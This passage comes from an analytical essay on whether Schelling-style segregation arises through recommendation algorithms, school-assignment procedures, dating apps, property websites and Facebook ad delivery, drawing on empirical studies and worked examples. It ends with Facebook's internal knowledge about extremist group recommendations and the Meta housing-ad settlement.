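Users can follow more conservative accounts without becoming more separated. Compared with chronological order, X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank from 47.0 to 44.9 percentage points, so on this measure the algorithm separated people slightly less. However, it boosted activists on the user's own side more than those on the other.

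Brown, Ventura and colleagues, in *Offline partisan segregation exceeds online echo chambers in the United States*, infer from the experiment that the algorithm increased contact with the other side, because Twitter's users leaned left. That may be too optimistic, since political opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and the averages for followed accounts don't show whether the people who followed new conservative accounts already agreed with them.

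The experiment does support one step in Törnberg's argument that filtering can preserve mixed communities, namely that it keeps people from leaving. Among those who had used the chronological feed before, people who switched to the algorithm were about five percentage points less likely to cut back on X. But they may have stayed for reasons other than like-minded company, since the algorithm also favoured entertainment and popular posts, and the posts it showed had nearly five times as many likes on average. People can also stay on X while leaving a particular community on it.

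An experiment of this kind could hardly detect a cascade. The participants were scattered across a huge platform, so if one of them left or followed someone new, the others' surroundings stayed practically the same. To look for a Schelling effect, researchers would have to change the software for whole communities chosen at random and compare how their memberships developed. Changing the order of posts also reveals little about software that suggests friends or groups, which can affect memberships more directly.

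Gauthier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which other researchers used a browser extension to reorder posts on X. Moving posts hostile to the other party up or down the feed changed how people felt about that party. This could affect separation in the long run, since people who come to dislike the other side will presumably tolerate less of its company. X's own algorithm did not change these feelings over seven weeks.

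### Whether people sort between platforms

Before the 2020 election, some platforms had much more uniform audiences than others. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 117 million political posts from nine platforms. The variance of users' political leanings was 0.16 on both Facebook and Twitter but only 0.06 on Gab and Parler, two small platforms popular with the American right. It was 0.04 on Reddit, where the sample leaned left.

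These figures seem to conflict with an earlier finding. *The echo chamber effect on social media* (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2021) reports that news consumption was more segregated on Facebook than on Reddit. Both results can be right, because Facebook has many users on both sides, who can form separate camps, while on a platform where nearly everyone leans the same way there is hardly anyone to be separated from. The 2020 data for Reddit also covered only selected political communities, so the site as a whole may have been more mixed.

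Bans caused some of the sorting. In June 2020, Reddit closed r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum with nearly 800,000 users, for breaking its rules on harassment and hate speech. A successor, Patriots.Win, received 58% of the links users posted on Scored, another of the nine platforms. In Schelling's terms, this is segregation by an organisation, which requires no chain of individual choices.

Like-minded groups can also attract more attention. *Identifying and characterizing ideologically homogeneous clusters on Twitter and Parler* reports that in discussion of the 2020 election, like-minded clusters were larger on Parler than on Twitter. It also found that posts from these clusters received more interactions on both platforms than posts from other clusters of the same size. Software that ranks posts by predicted engagement would tend to favour these posts, even though its formula has no term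 for political agreement.

*Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the news sites that users linked to during the 2020 and 2024 election campaigns. On Twitter (now X), the share of links to left and centre-left sites fell from 64% to 44%. Bluesky, a newer platform, had a strongly left-leaning audience, and Truth Social, Trump's own platform, had a mostly far-right one. The combined users of X and Bluesky in 2024 had a distribution of political leanings similar to that of Twitter's users in 2020.

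This suggests that part of Twitter's left-leaning audience moved to Bluesky, but the study didn't follow anyone from one platform to the other and makes no strong claim about causes. It also tracked 6,786 people who posted on Twitter during both campaigns. Of those who leaned left in 2020, 96% still leaned left in 2024, and 87% of those who leaned right still leaned right. In a simulation where people's leanings changed at random, the figures were 91% and 88%.

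The simulation probably exaggerates random change. It lets a user's average leaning vary as much as the leanings of their individual posts, although an average over ten or more posts would normally vary much less. Right-leaning users may therefore have changed sides somewhat more often than expected by chance. Still, few users on either side switched, so it is reasonable to treat opinions as fixed over four years, as Törnberg's model does. But these users all stayed, so their posts can't show why others left.

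Survey data show more clearly who withdrew. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses the American National Election Studies, which interviewed representative samples of 7,449 people after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 one. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of posts on Twitter was about 45 percentage points higher than Republican voters'. By 2024, Republicans' share was slightly higher. Democrats still slightly outnumbered Republicans among all users of X (formerly Twitter), but many of them had stopped posting and only visited.

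This is the opposite of what Schelling's mechanism predicts, because the larger group withdrew while the smaller one largely stayed. Democrats were not outnumbered in their feeds either, at least in mid-2023, when conservative posts made up only 9.3% of the political posts the algorithm showed them. Something other than the mix of users must have started the change, and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 and the management changes that followed are an obvious candidate. A cascade could have continued the change later, as the remaining Democrats saw fewer posts from their own side, but two surveys four years apart can't show whether it did.

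The surveys also provide some evidence against the idea that platforms are drifting apart. In 2024, every major platform still had more Democratic than Republican users, and the differences between platforms had narrowed since 2020. X moved close to an even balance, making it less one-sided than Twitter had been. Smaller platforms, grouped as "other" in the survey, moved about 20 points towards the Democrats, but their combined audience didn't grow significantly. Strongly one-sided platforms exist, but most Americans' social media use takes place elsewhere. Respondents also used 2.6 platforms on average, so someone who joins a one-sided platform may still use a mixed one.

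People who stop posting but keep reading complicate studies of separation. A Democrat who does this on X still counts as a user and still sees what Republicans write, but seems to everyone else to have left. Törnberg found that people who feel most strongly for their own party and against the other one also post the most, and that this link grew stronger between 2020 and 2024, especially on X. The other side therefore looks more extreme than it is, and users may leave because of an impression that the membership figures don't support.

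### How separated users are compared with life offline

In Törnberg's model, people can end up meeting nobody who disagrees with them. Few Twitter users were in that position in early 2023. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* covers about 950,000 American voters whose Twitter accounts the researchers could identify. For each person, it compares the share of supporters of their own party among their 1,000 nearest neighbours with the share among the accounts they followed:

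| Share from own party | 10th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' neighbours | 42% | 55% | 71% | 86% | 93% |
| Accounts Democrats followed | 36% | 52% | 66% | 78% | 86% |
| Republicans' neighbours | 31% | 44% | 57% | 68% | 77% |
| Accounts Republicans followed | 20% | 33% | 51% | 72% | 88% |

Median isolation was lower online than in neighbourhoods for both parties. But Republicans varied more online, and the most isolated quarter of them there had networks that were more one-sided than the neighbourhoods of the most isolated quarter offline. Republicans over 60 were the only demographic group that was typically more isolated online.

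These shares don't adjust for the relative size of the two parties. A rough way to adjust is to compare the Democratic share around Democrats with the Democratic share around Republicans. Assuming everyone belongs to one party or the other, the typical Democrat's neighbours are 71% Democratic and the typical Republican's are 43%, a difference of 28 percentage points. For the accounts they follow, the difference is 17 points. Some accounts belong to neither party, so the true online difference is probably a little larger, but it would have to be much larger to match the difference between neighbourhoods.

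Neighbours and followed accounts are not equivalent, because people choose the accounts they follow but may never speak to most of their 1,000 nearest neighbours. But in a survey of 2,270 people, those with one-sided neighbourhoods also tended to have one-sided groups of friends and colleagues. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* (2024) also finds more isolation offline than online, whether it measures where people live or whom they physically encounter.

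The moderate separation on Twitter fits Törnberg's argument that follow networks shouldn't tip, but it isn't evidence about forums and group chats, where the model predicts much stronger separation. Brown and colleagues also found that people with one-sided neighbourhoods tend to have one-sided networks on Twitter. Some of the separation online may therefore carry over from offline life, for instance because people follow others they already know.

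### When hostile contact looks like isolation

Two groups can appear more or less separated depending on which kind of contact researchers count. In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) studied a Dutch dispute over Zwarte Piet ("Black Pete"), a character in the Sinterklaas celebrations whom white people traditionally play in blackface. They collected about 430,000 tweets by 81,700 users from December 2017 to May 2019. After labelling a sample by hand, they trained a program to classify whether a tweet agreed or disagreed with the person it mentioned.

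When Keuchenius and colleagues counted only retweets, the two sides seemed almost separate, with just 3.5% of links connecting a supporter of Zwarte Piet to an opponent. When they counted mentions, 64.5% of links connected the two sides. Random mentions would have done so at most half the time, if each side had received the same share of mentions as it sent. Twitter users therefore often addressed the other side, but 81.6% of the links between the sides were negative, while 96.6% of the links within a side were positive.

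Retweets usually express approval, so a network of retweets leaves out most hostile contact. Many studies that found echo chambers on Twitter used retweets, and many that found none used mentions. Both groups of researchers may have described their data correctly, because the users were separated in whom they supported but not in whom they encountered.

The Dutch study covers one dispute in one country, and people who tweet about it probably have stronger feelings than most. But it raises a difficulty for the models of online communities, in which a person who meets too many opponents leaves. Many users in the Dutch debate sought out their opponents to attack them. Some of those attacked may well have left, since the study doesn't follow individuals over time. If they did, hostility could have driven them away, rather than the number of people who disagreed with them. A model that counts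 only similar and different contacts can't distinguish a forum where nine in ten people disagree politely from one where the same proportion disagree abusively, although the same person might stay in the first and leave the second.

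## Testing the mechanism on schools, dating and housing

A pupil can attend only one school at a time, and most households have one home, while a person can belong to several online groups. Whoever takes a place also keeps somebody else out and changes the mix for everyone already there. In these respects, a system that assigns school places is closer to Schelling's board than a feed is. But it places a whole year group at once, so families can react to the result only when the next year group applies.

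### How deferred acceptance assigns places

Amsterdam's secondary schools have used a procedure called deferred acceptance since 2015, as Oosterbeek, Sóvágó and van der Klaauw (2019), in *Why Are Schools Segregated?*, explain. Each pupil ranks as many schools as they like, and a program then works through the lists:

1. Every pupil applies to the first school on their list.
2. Each school puts its applicants in order, first by priority (for example, for pupils with an older sibling there) and then by lottery number. It provisionally keeps as many as it has room for and rejects the rest.
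3. Every rejected pupil applies to the next school on their list.
4. Each school compares the new applicants with those it has kept so far, and again keeps the highest in the order. A pupil can lose a provisional place at this step.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no school rejects anyone. The provisional places then become final.

Since no place is final until the end, pupils lose nothing by putting their real favourite first. Until 2014, Amsterdam used a version of the Boston mechanism, in which the places given in each round are final. A pupil rejected by a popular school may then find that their second choice is already full.

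In deferred acceptance, one pupil's application can push another pupil out of a school, and that pupil then pushes out a third somewhere else. The pupils in this chain move because a school is full, not because of who the other pupils are.

Suppose there are two schools, North and South, with 100 places each, and 100 blue and 100 green pupils. Sixty blue and 40 green pupils rank North first, and the others rank South first. Each school gets exactly 100 applications, so the program stops after one round. North's intake is 60% blue and South's is 60% green, which gives a dissimilarity index of 0.2. Every pupil gets their first choice, so the algorithm adds no segregation beyond what their preferences produce.

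If one school is oversubscribed, the priority rules matter too. Suppose 80 blue and 60 green pupils rank North first. The index based on first choices alone is again 0.2. With a lottery, North admits about 57 blue and 43 green pupils, and the index falls to 0.14. But if North gives priority to children who live nearby, and the blue pupils are the ones who do, it admits all 80 blue applicants and only 20 green ones. The index then rises to 0.6, even though the algorithm and the pupils' lists are unchanged.

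### When next year's families react

Now go back to the 60:40 split and suppose that next year's families look at it before they rank the schools. Let *p* be the blue share at North, which is also the green share at South. Suppose that the odds of a pupil choosing the school where their own group is in the majority are

1.5 × *e*^(*b*(2*p* − 1)).

The 1.5 stands for the reasons that produced the 60:40 split in the first place, such as location. The difference between the two schools in the share of a pupil's own group is 2*p* − 1, and *b* is how strongly families react to it. The split at North then develops like this:

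| Strength of reaction (*b*) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60:40 | 60:40 | 60:40 | 60:40 | 60:40 |
| 1 | 60:40 | 65:35 | 67:33 | 68:32 | 68:32 |
| 2 | 60:40 | 69:31 | 76:24 | 84:16 | 87:13 |
| 4 | 60:40 | 77:23 | 93:7 | 99:1 | 99:1 |

Every pupil gets their first choice in every year, even in the bottom row.

If families had no other reason to prefer either school, the 1.5 would become 1 and an even split could last. A small chance imbalance would be about *b*/2 times as large the next year, so the tipping point is *b* = 2. When *b* is 1, a split of 52:48 shrinks to 51:49 and then disappears. When *b* is 4, it grows to 54:46, then 58:42, and ends at 98:2. Families' reactions only magnify differences that exist for other reasons when *b* is below 2, but can separate the schools by themselves when it is higher.

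### School choice in Amsterdam

Oosterbeek and colleagues studied about 18,900 pupils who entered secondary school from 2015 to 2017. Just over half had what Dutch statistics call a non-Western background, meaning at least one parent or grandparent from Turkey, Africa, Latin America or most of Asia. Primary-school teachers assign pupils to one of four tracks by ability, and pupils can then choose any school that offers their track. The average pupil has 11 such schools within five kilometres of home.

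The dissimilarity index between the two groups was 0.481 after the match, and would have been 0.485 if all the pupils had got their first choice. Assigning pupils at random would have given about 0.10. The algorithm therefore left the separation in pupils' lists almost unchanged, as in the example with two schools. The change of algorithm made no clear difference either, since the index was 0.492 in the last year of the Boston mechanism and between 0.475 and 0.490 in the next three years.

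Oosterbeek and colleagues tested how much of this was due to where pupils live by replacing each non-Western pupil's list with that of a randomly chosen Western pupil from the same neighbourhood and track. Most of the separation within tracks disappeared. Using an index that can be split into parts, they attributed 42% of the total separation to tracking, 46% to differences in preferences and only 7% to where pupils live. The published version, *Preference heterogeneity and school segregation* (2021), gives the share for preferences as 40%.

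*Heterogeneous preferences and segregation* (2025) contrasts Amsterdam with Boston's pre-kindergarten system, where another study found that residence had more to do with segregation than preferences did.

The Amsterdam data also give a rough value for *b*, because Oosterbeek and colleagues estimated how pupils' lists varied with each school's composition the year before. In the track that leads to professional colleges, a ten-percentage-point rise in a school's share of non-Western pupils lowered the odds of a Western pupil choosing it by 12% and raised those of a non-Western pupil by 8%. Averaged over the two groups, this corresponds to a *b* of about 1. In the other tracks, *b* ranges from about 0.5 to 1.3. It is lowest in the university track, where non-Western pupils also tended to avoid schools with many non-Western pupils, though less than Western pupils did.

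All of these values are below 2, so an even mixture wouldn't tip by itself. Feedback can still have a large effect below the tipping point, as in the example with *b* = 1, where it raises the index from 0.20 to 0.37.

This calculation assumes that pupils were reacting to composition, which the estimates don't establish. A school with many non-Western pupils may also offer facilities or guidance that suit them better, and they could be choosing it for that reason. The estimates could also be wrong in the other direction. *A data-driven agent-based model of primary school segregation in Amsterdam* (2024) warns that standard estimates of school preferences can mislead because they don't account for feedback between households.

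That study simulates the feedback instead, with a model calibrated to the city's primary schools. Households weigh a school's composition against its distance, and substantial separation emerges even when they are relatively tolerant. This is Schelling's result in a more realistic setting, though still a simulated one.

Schools can also end up more separated than the neighbourhoods around them. Dignum, Athieniti and colleagues (2022) simulated households that first choose where to live and then choose a school by distance and composition. Under many conditions, schools were more separated than neighbourhoods even though households were equally tolerant about both, so the gap doesn't by itself show that parents are less tolerant about classmates. *Can ethnic tolerance curb self-reinforcing school segregation?* (2020) uses a similar two-stage design and acknowledges that it leaves out families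 who move house to get into a school.

How parents choose schools may matter as much as how tolerant they are. *Empirically Estimating an Agent-Based Model of School Choice on Household-Level Register Data* (2025) finds that rules of thumb describe Dutch households' choices of primary school better than traditional rational-choice models do. If parents use a cut-off, such as never considering a school where few pupils are similar to their own child, they could react weakly to a school's composition at most levels but very strongly near the cut-off. An average value of *b* would then understate the risk of tipping.

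The separation in Amsterdam's secondary schools doesn't exceed what pupils put on their lists, but it may still exceed what they want. Pupils can only rank the schools that exist, with the composition that earlier pupils gave them. Someone who would most like an evenly mixed school may have none nearby to put first, and we can't tell from the lists how many pupils are in that position.

### Whether online dating mixes people

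Partners are scarce too, since people usually stop looking once they find one. But in *The Strength of Absent Ties*, Hergovich and Ortega (2017) predicted that online dating would mix people, and contrasted this with Schelling's result.

In their model, everyone wants the partner whose personality is closest to their own, whatever that person's race. People can only marry someone they know, however, and they mostly know people of their own race. Two people of the same race know each other with probability *p*, and two people of different races with a lower probability *q*. Online dating introduces strangers, which raises *q*. With two races of equal size, the expected share of interracial marriages is

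*q*/(*p* + *q*).

If everyone knows everyone else of their own race (*p* = 1) and *q* rises from 0 to 0.1, this share rises from 0 to 9%. It would be 50% if race had no influence on whom people know. The share rises much faster if people can also marry friends of friends, because someone with a single acquaintance of another race can then marry anyone that acquaintance knows. In that case, an average of one such acquaintance per person raises interracial marriage to more than 90% of its level under full mixing.

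The prediction differs from Schelling's because the model makes different assumptions. Nobody in the basic model prefers their own race or reacts to whom others marry. Only a lack of contact separates people, so more contact brings them together. Hergovich and Ortega got similar results after adding racial preferences, but in their model one couple's choice still doesn't affect what other people want.

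The model does allow chain reactions, because a new couple may leave two former partners without a match. In one example, a society has two marriages, both interracial. One new acquaintance across racial lines leads to three marriages, only one of them interracial. Such cases are rare, and additional contacts increase mixing on average.

As a test, Hergovich and Ortega compared American states as broadband spread between 2000 and 2016. For each additional broadband line per 100 people, the probability that a married person's spouse was of another race was about 0.05 percentage points higher three years later. This is weak evidence about dating sites, because broadband also changed much else in people's lives.

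Hwang, de Paula and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages*, looked at individual platforms. Their data cover 766,074 American heads of household who married between 2008 and 2018. Of these, 87.7% had a spouse of the same race, compared with about 56% if people had paired at random across the country. As a measure of each platform's popularity, they used how often people in a state searched for its name. The table gives the change in same-race marriages, in percentage points, when popularity rises by one standard deviation:

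| Platform | Filter by race (checked in 2022) | Change in same-race marriages |
|---|---|---|
| Tinder | None | −0.9 |
| eHarmony | Paying users only | −0.4 |
| Hinge, OkCupid, Plenty of Fish | Yes | No clear effect |
| Match.com | Paying users only | +0.5 |
| Zoosk | Yes | +0.5 |

Tinder had the largest effect and was the only one of the eleven platforms without a filter for race or education. But filters don't explain the whole pattern, since three platforms with a race filter had no clear effect and eHarmony seems to have increased mixing. The estimate for Tinder falls just short of conventional statistical significance when the analysis includes all eleven platforms.

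Hwang and colleagues' own survey is better evidence of what filters do. People with a strong preference for partners of their own race were more likely to use a race filter. In sparsely populated areas, people with this preference who used a filter were more likely to meet a same-race partner online, but those who didn't use one were not. In densely populated areas, people who met online were less likely to marry someone of their own race, unless they strongly preferred a same-race partner.

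Studies of how couples met give mixed results. Hergovich and Ortega cite an analysis by Reuben Thomas in which American couples who met online were 6–7% more likely to be interracial, after accounting for the diversity of the places where they lived. Pew Research Center (2019) also found more diversity among couples who met online, but attributed this to age, because younger people are more likely to have a partner who differs from them however they meet. According to UBC Magazine's *Dating in the digital age*, online dating in Canada didn't lead to more interracial couples than offline dating in general. But same-race couples were more common among people whose family or friends had introduced them than among people who had met online, which supports the idea that people's existing contacts help keep them apart.

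Evidence about education is also inconsistent. Economists at two Federal Reserve banks and Haverford College link dating apps to more marriages between similar people and, through those marriages, to rising income inequality, according to Fortune (2024). But the trend they describe began in 1980, well before dating apps existed. Hwang and colleagues found almost no effect on how often people married someone with the same level of education.

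Online dating therefore seems to have left racial separation among couples unchanged or reduced it slightly. There is also little sign that it separates people more than they want, since the people who sorted themselves by race online mostly had a strong preference for doing so.

### What a dating app can learn from its users

An app that learns from users' choices may separate people more than any user asked it to, whereas a filter only applies the user's own settings. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, shows each user only a few profiles a day and favours those it predicts are likely to lead to a mutual like. *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024) describes how users complained of too little ethnic diversity in these suggestions. The algorithm had no data on ethnicity and no access to photos, but it learned from profile texts and from whom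 people liked.

Suppose 90% of an app's users are white, and everyone likes 20% of the profiles they see from their own group and 10% of the others. The chance that two people like each other is 4% within a group (0.2 × 0.2) and 1% between groups (0.1 × 0.1). The twofold preference becomes a fourfold difference because both people have to agree. A white user's chance of matching with a random other user is 3.7%, and a non-white user's is 1.3%. If the app shows users only the profiles they are most likely to match with, and both groups have enough of these, everyone will see only their own group, even though they would have liked 10% of the profiles from the other.

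In this example, what users see is clearly more separated than they prefer. It is unknown whether the same happened on Breeze. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded in 2023 that the app showed non-white users less often, but nobody had measured this. The Institute inferred it from assumptions the company itself had put forward about users' preferences and the algorithm.

Non-white users who get few matches might give up on the app, leaving fewer matches for those who stay. This feedback could produce a Schelling effect, but it is weak with the numbers above. If half of the non-white users left, the chance of a match for the others would fall only from 1.3% to 1.2%, because most of their matches are with white users.

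Reports about OkCupid, another dating platform, conflict. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) says that OkCupid's founder, Christian Rudder, claimed the site's match scores are the best way to predict a user's race. But Hergovich and Ortega cite a 2009 analysis by Rudder as showing that users were about equally compatible across races. They also cite a study by Kevin Lewis in which people became more willing to date outside their race after interacting with someone of another race on a dating site. If so, an app that showed people only their own group would also deprive them of an experience that might have changed their preferences.

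### Searching for a home

A property website influences which vacancies people consider. In Mauro and Pappalardo's simulation, changing only the order in which the site listed vacancies raised or lowered separation by roughly 15%.

A website can also change how far people look. Gambetta, Mauro and Pappalardo (2023), in *Mobility constraints in segregation models*, varied this on a board of 2,500 squares. Seventy per cent of the squares are occupied, 30% of the people belong to the minority, and everyone wants at least 30% of their neighbours to be similar. A discontented person moves to a vacant square with a probability proportional to

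*r*^α × *d*^β,

where *d* is the distance to the square and *r* is its appeal, which is greatest in the centre of the city. If β is negative, people prefer to stay close to where they are. If α is positive, they are drawn towards the centre.

| How people choose a square | Average share of similar neighbours | Steps until everyone is content |
|---|---|---|
| At random (α = 0, β = 0) | 0.79 | About 20 |
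| Strongly prefer short moves (β = −5) | 0.73 | About 256 |
| Strongly prefer long moves (β = 5) | 0.80 | About 21 |
| Strongly drawn to the centre (α = 3) | 0.81 | About 261 |

With groups of these sizes, a random arrangement would give 0.58. Short moves therefore reduce the separation above chance by more than a quarter, from 0.21 to 0.15. When people move only short distances, the board changes slowly, and everyone is content while it is still close to its mixed starting arrangement.

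A few people, nearly all from the minority, account for the long waits in the bottom row. In one run that combined both constraints, nine of the 1,750 residents stayed discontented far longer than the rest. Most were stuck in a ring around the centre because they kept choosing nearby, attractive squares where they were outnumbered.

In Schelling's own model, people moved to the nearest square that suited them. In that respect it is closer to the version with short moves than to the random movement that Gambetta and colleagues call the original Schelling model.

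The model suggests that a property website that makes it easier to find homes on the other side of the city could increase separation among people who would otherwise have stayed nearby. It would make almost no difference for people who already search everywhere. The order of the listings seems to have a larger effect than their distance, although the two simulations measure separation differently. Neither uses data on what real websites show or how people respond.

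In both simulations, people end up far more separated than their thresholds require. The same seems true of actual housing in the United States, where black residents in the 1990s mostly lived in less mixed neighbourhoods than they said they preferred. But that gap existed before people searched for homes online, so property websites can't have created it, though they may have widened or narrowed it since.

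## Judging whether anyone intended the result

If property websites have widened the gap between the neighbourhoods black Americans prefer and the ones they live in, the owners of those websites will probably reply that nobody intended it. The reply can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would show that it is false | Does Schelling's model support it? |
|---|---|---|
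| No user wanted separation | Users choose separate company even when a mixed alternative is available | Yes, as a possibility, because people who accept a mixture can still end up apart |
| No designer aimed at separation | Plans, instructions or objectives that ask for it | No, because the model has no designer |
| No designer knew about it | Internal measurements, or outside studies that reached the company | No, for the same reason |

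In Schelling's model, only the residents make decisions. A platform also has an owner, who chooses what the software should maximise, can watch the result, and can change the program if the result is unwelcome. An owner who learns that the software separates people and leaves it unchanged can still say that no user wanted this and no engineer aimed at it, but can no longer say that nobody knew about it.

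### Invisible-hand explanations

Philosophers call an account like Schelling's an invisible-hand explanation. It shows how a pattern that looks as if somebody must have planned it could come from people who had no such pattern in mind. Robert Nozick introduced the term in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), borrowing Adam Smith's image, and gave Schelling's model as one of his examples. Ullmann-Margalit (1978), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, made the first major attempt to define the concept more exactly.

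Nozick thought two kinds of process were important. In an equilibrium process, such as Schelling's checkerboard, each person adjusts to local conditions, and each adjustment changes the conditions for others nearby. A filtering process eliminates whatever doesn't fit a pattern.

Software companies often develop their products by filtering changes. A company may try hundreds of small changes to its ranking and keep the ones that make people spend more time on the site. If separating people has that effect, the changes it keeps will tend to separate people, although no engineer proposed them for that reason. This is only partly an invisible-hand process, because someone chose time on the site as the test, and someone could check what else those changes did.

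An unplanned pattern isn't necessarily good. In *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason*, Ullmann-Margalit (1997) distinguishes aggregative explanations, which add up individual actions to show how a pattern arose, from evolutionary ones, which explain why it has survived. She argues that conservatives' use of the invisible hand against social planners comes from confusing the two. A pattern that has survived because it is useful may deserve some respect. Schelling's explanation is aggregative and gives no reason to think separation is useful to anybody.

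Showing that a pattern could arise without a plan does not show that it did. Nozick called an explanation "potential" if it would be the right one were everything in it true, and a real pattern can have several potential explanations. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica bought Facebook housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". A housing ad on Facebook could therefore have reached only white people because the advertiser excluded everyone else, or because the software predicted that white people were more likely to click.

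### Advertisements aimed at everyone

To find out what the software did by itself, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, took the advertiser's choices out of the comparison. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, gave the ads they were comparing the same target audience, and recorded who saw them. Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's viewers, so they had to develop a way of estimating it. The table shows some of the most uneven results:

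| Subject of the ad | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| Bodybuilding | Over 80% men |
| Cosmetics | Over 90% women |
| Hip-hop | Over 85% black |
| Country music | Over 80% white |
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Jobs as supermarket cashiers | 85% women |
| Jobs at taxi companies | 75% black |

Housing ads with the same targeting and budget also reached different audiences. The audience was over 72% black for some ads and about 51% black for others.

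Part of the reason is that Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an ad, and the winner depends on both the bid and the software's estimate of how relevant the ad is to that user. Ali and colleagues tested whether this estimate came from viewers' reactions to the ad. They made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the software could still detect the picture. The ads still went to different audiences. Viewers couldn't have reacted to differences they couldn't see, so the software must have classified the images itself and predicted whom they would interest. It presumably learned to make these predictions from people's reactions to earlier ads, so users' past choices would still have played a part.

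Identical ads also reached different audiences depending on their budget, with over 55% men when it was very low and under 45% when it was high. If advertisers in general compete harder for women's attention, an ad with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women. Advertisers who bid more to reach women don't intend to keep other advertisers' job ads from them, so this is a real invisible-hand result, though it depends on an auction that Facebook designed.

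Neither result is a Schelling effect, because nobody saw or missed an ad because of who else was seeing it. No user wanted the outcome, but that means little here, since a woman who never sees a job ad cannot make a choice about it. The experiment also gives no evidence that Facebook aimed for the outcome.

When the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook over its advertising, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a role in discrimination. The experiment by Ali and colleagues provided some evidence, which made it harder for the company to claim it didn't know. They point out that the experiment covers only their own ads and doesn't show how Facebook delivers housing or job ads in general, but anyone who read it would have had a reason to check.

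### The settlement with Meta

The US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, on June 21, 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department, the complaint alleged that the algorithms choosing who saw housing ads relied partly on legally protected characteristics, such as race and sex. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, gave up one of its targeting tools for housing ads, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System".

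Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. For each ad, the system compares the people who saw it with the people who could have. Its measure of the difference, called variance, is

½ × the sum over all groups of |group's share of eligible views − group's share of the ad's actual views|.

Eligible views are the targeted users' views of all ads, from any advertiser, in the previous 30 days. If men and women each accounted for half of these, an ad whose views were 90% male would have a variance of ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the agreed targets were a variance of at most 0.1 by gender in 91.7% of ads and by race in 81%. When an ad's variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users. Meta estimates race from surnames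 and postcodes.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that an outside reviewer confirmed the system met the targets. It also announces plans to extend the system to job and credit ads. So Meta could measure and reduce this unevenness once it had agreed to do so.

However, the targets still allow a good deal of unevenness. Every ad counts equally, however many views it gets. Suppose 92 ads have 1,000 views each and eight have a million each. Meta could meet the target for gender by correcting only the 92 small ones, which would leave 99% of all views unchanged. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) gives another example. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero, although a hundred times as many men as women heard about the opportunity.

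Imana and colleagues also bought pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced variance, but the ads it adjusted reached fewer people for the same money. This extra cost was avoidable, because splitting an ad's budget between groups reached more people from every group, and more cheaply, than Meta's system did.

In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. If it ended on schedule, the settlement no longer requires Meta to correct its housing ads.

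### What Facebook knew about its groups

Users have more control over which groups they join than over which ads they see. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported on a 2016 internal presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher. She had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, most of them private or secret. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", and most of these joins came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

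The figure shows how people joined, which isn't quite the same as how many joined because of the tools. Suppose half of the people who joined through a recommendation would have joined anyway. Then 68 of every 100 joins would have happened without the tools, so recommendations raised the total by a little under half. It would also help to know the share for other groups. If the same tools accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, they were promoting groups in general rather than extremist ones in particular. People who join an extremist group may also still belong to mixed groups, so the figure doesn't measure separation.

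The article is much better evidence about what the company knew. The presentation concluded that "Our recommendation systems grow the problem", and other employees told the newspaper that the problem wasn't limited to Germany or to groups. In 2018, a team told senior executives that the algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone at Facebook wanted extremist groups to grow, but from 2016 onwards some staff knew that their growth was a side effect of the recommendation systems.

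A Facebook team called Common Ground worked on such problems in 2017 and 2018. One of its ideas was to recommend a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across. The team warned that some of its proposals were "antigrowth" and would require the company to "take a moral stance". Executives blocked or weakened many proposals from this team and others. One would have limited the spread of posts favoured by hyperactive users, who were far more partisan than average. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved it but cut its weight by 80%.

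Facebook disputed this picture. Guy Rosen, one of its executives, said the article used a few rejected initiatives to suggest indifference and ignored the company's significant efforts, according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook denies sidelining research on site's divisiveness* (2020). Zuckerberg had said earlier that year that Facebook tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarising. According to a later *Journal* report quoted by Election Law Blog, the company said it had fixed the recommendation problems, but an internal presentation from August 2020 described hyperpartisan American groups growing with the help of Facebook's tools. Mozilla's *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook* reports that the company then announced that the two features would stop recommending political groups, though Mozilla expected some to slip through.

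### Unintended separation in American law

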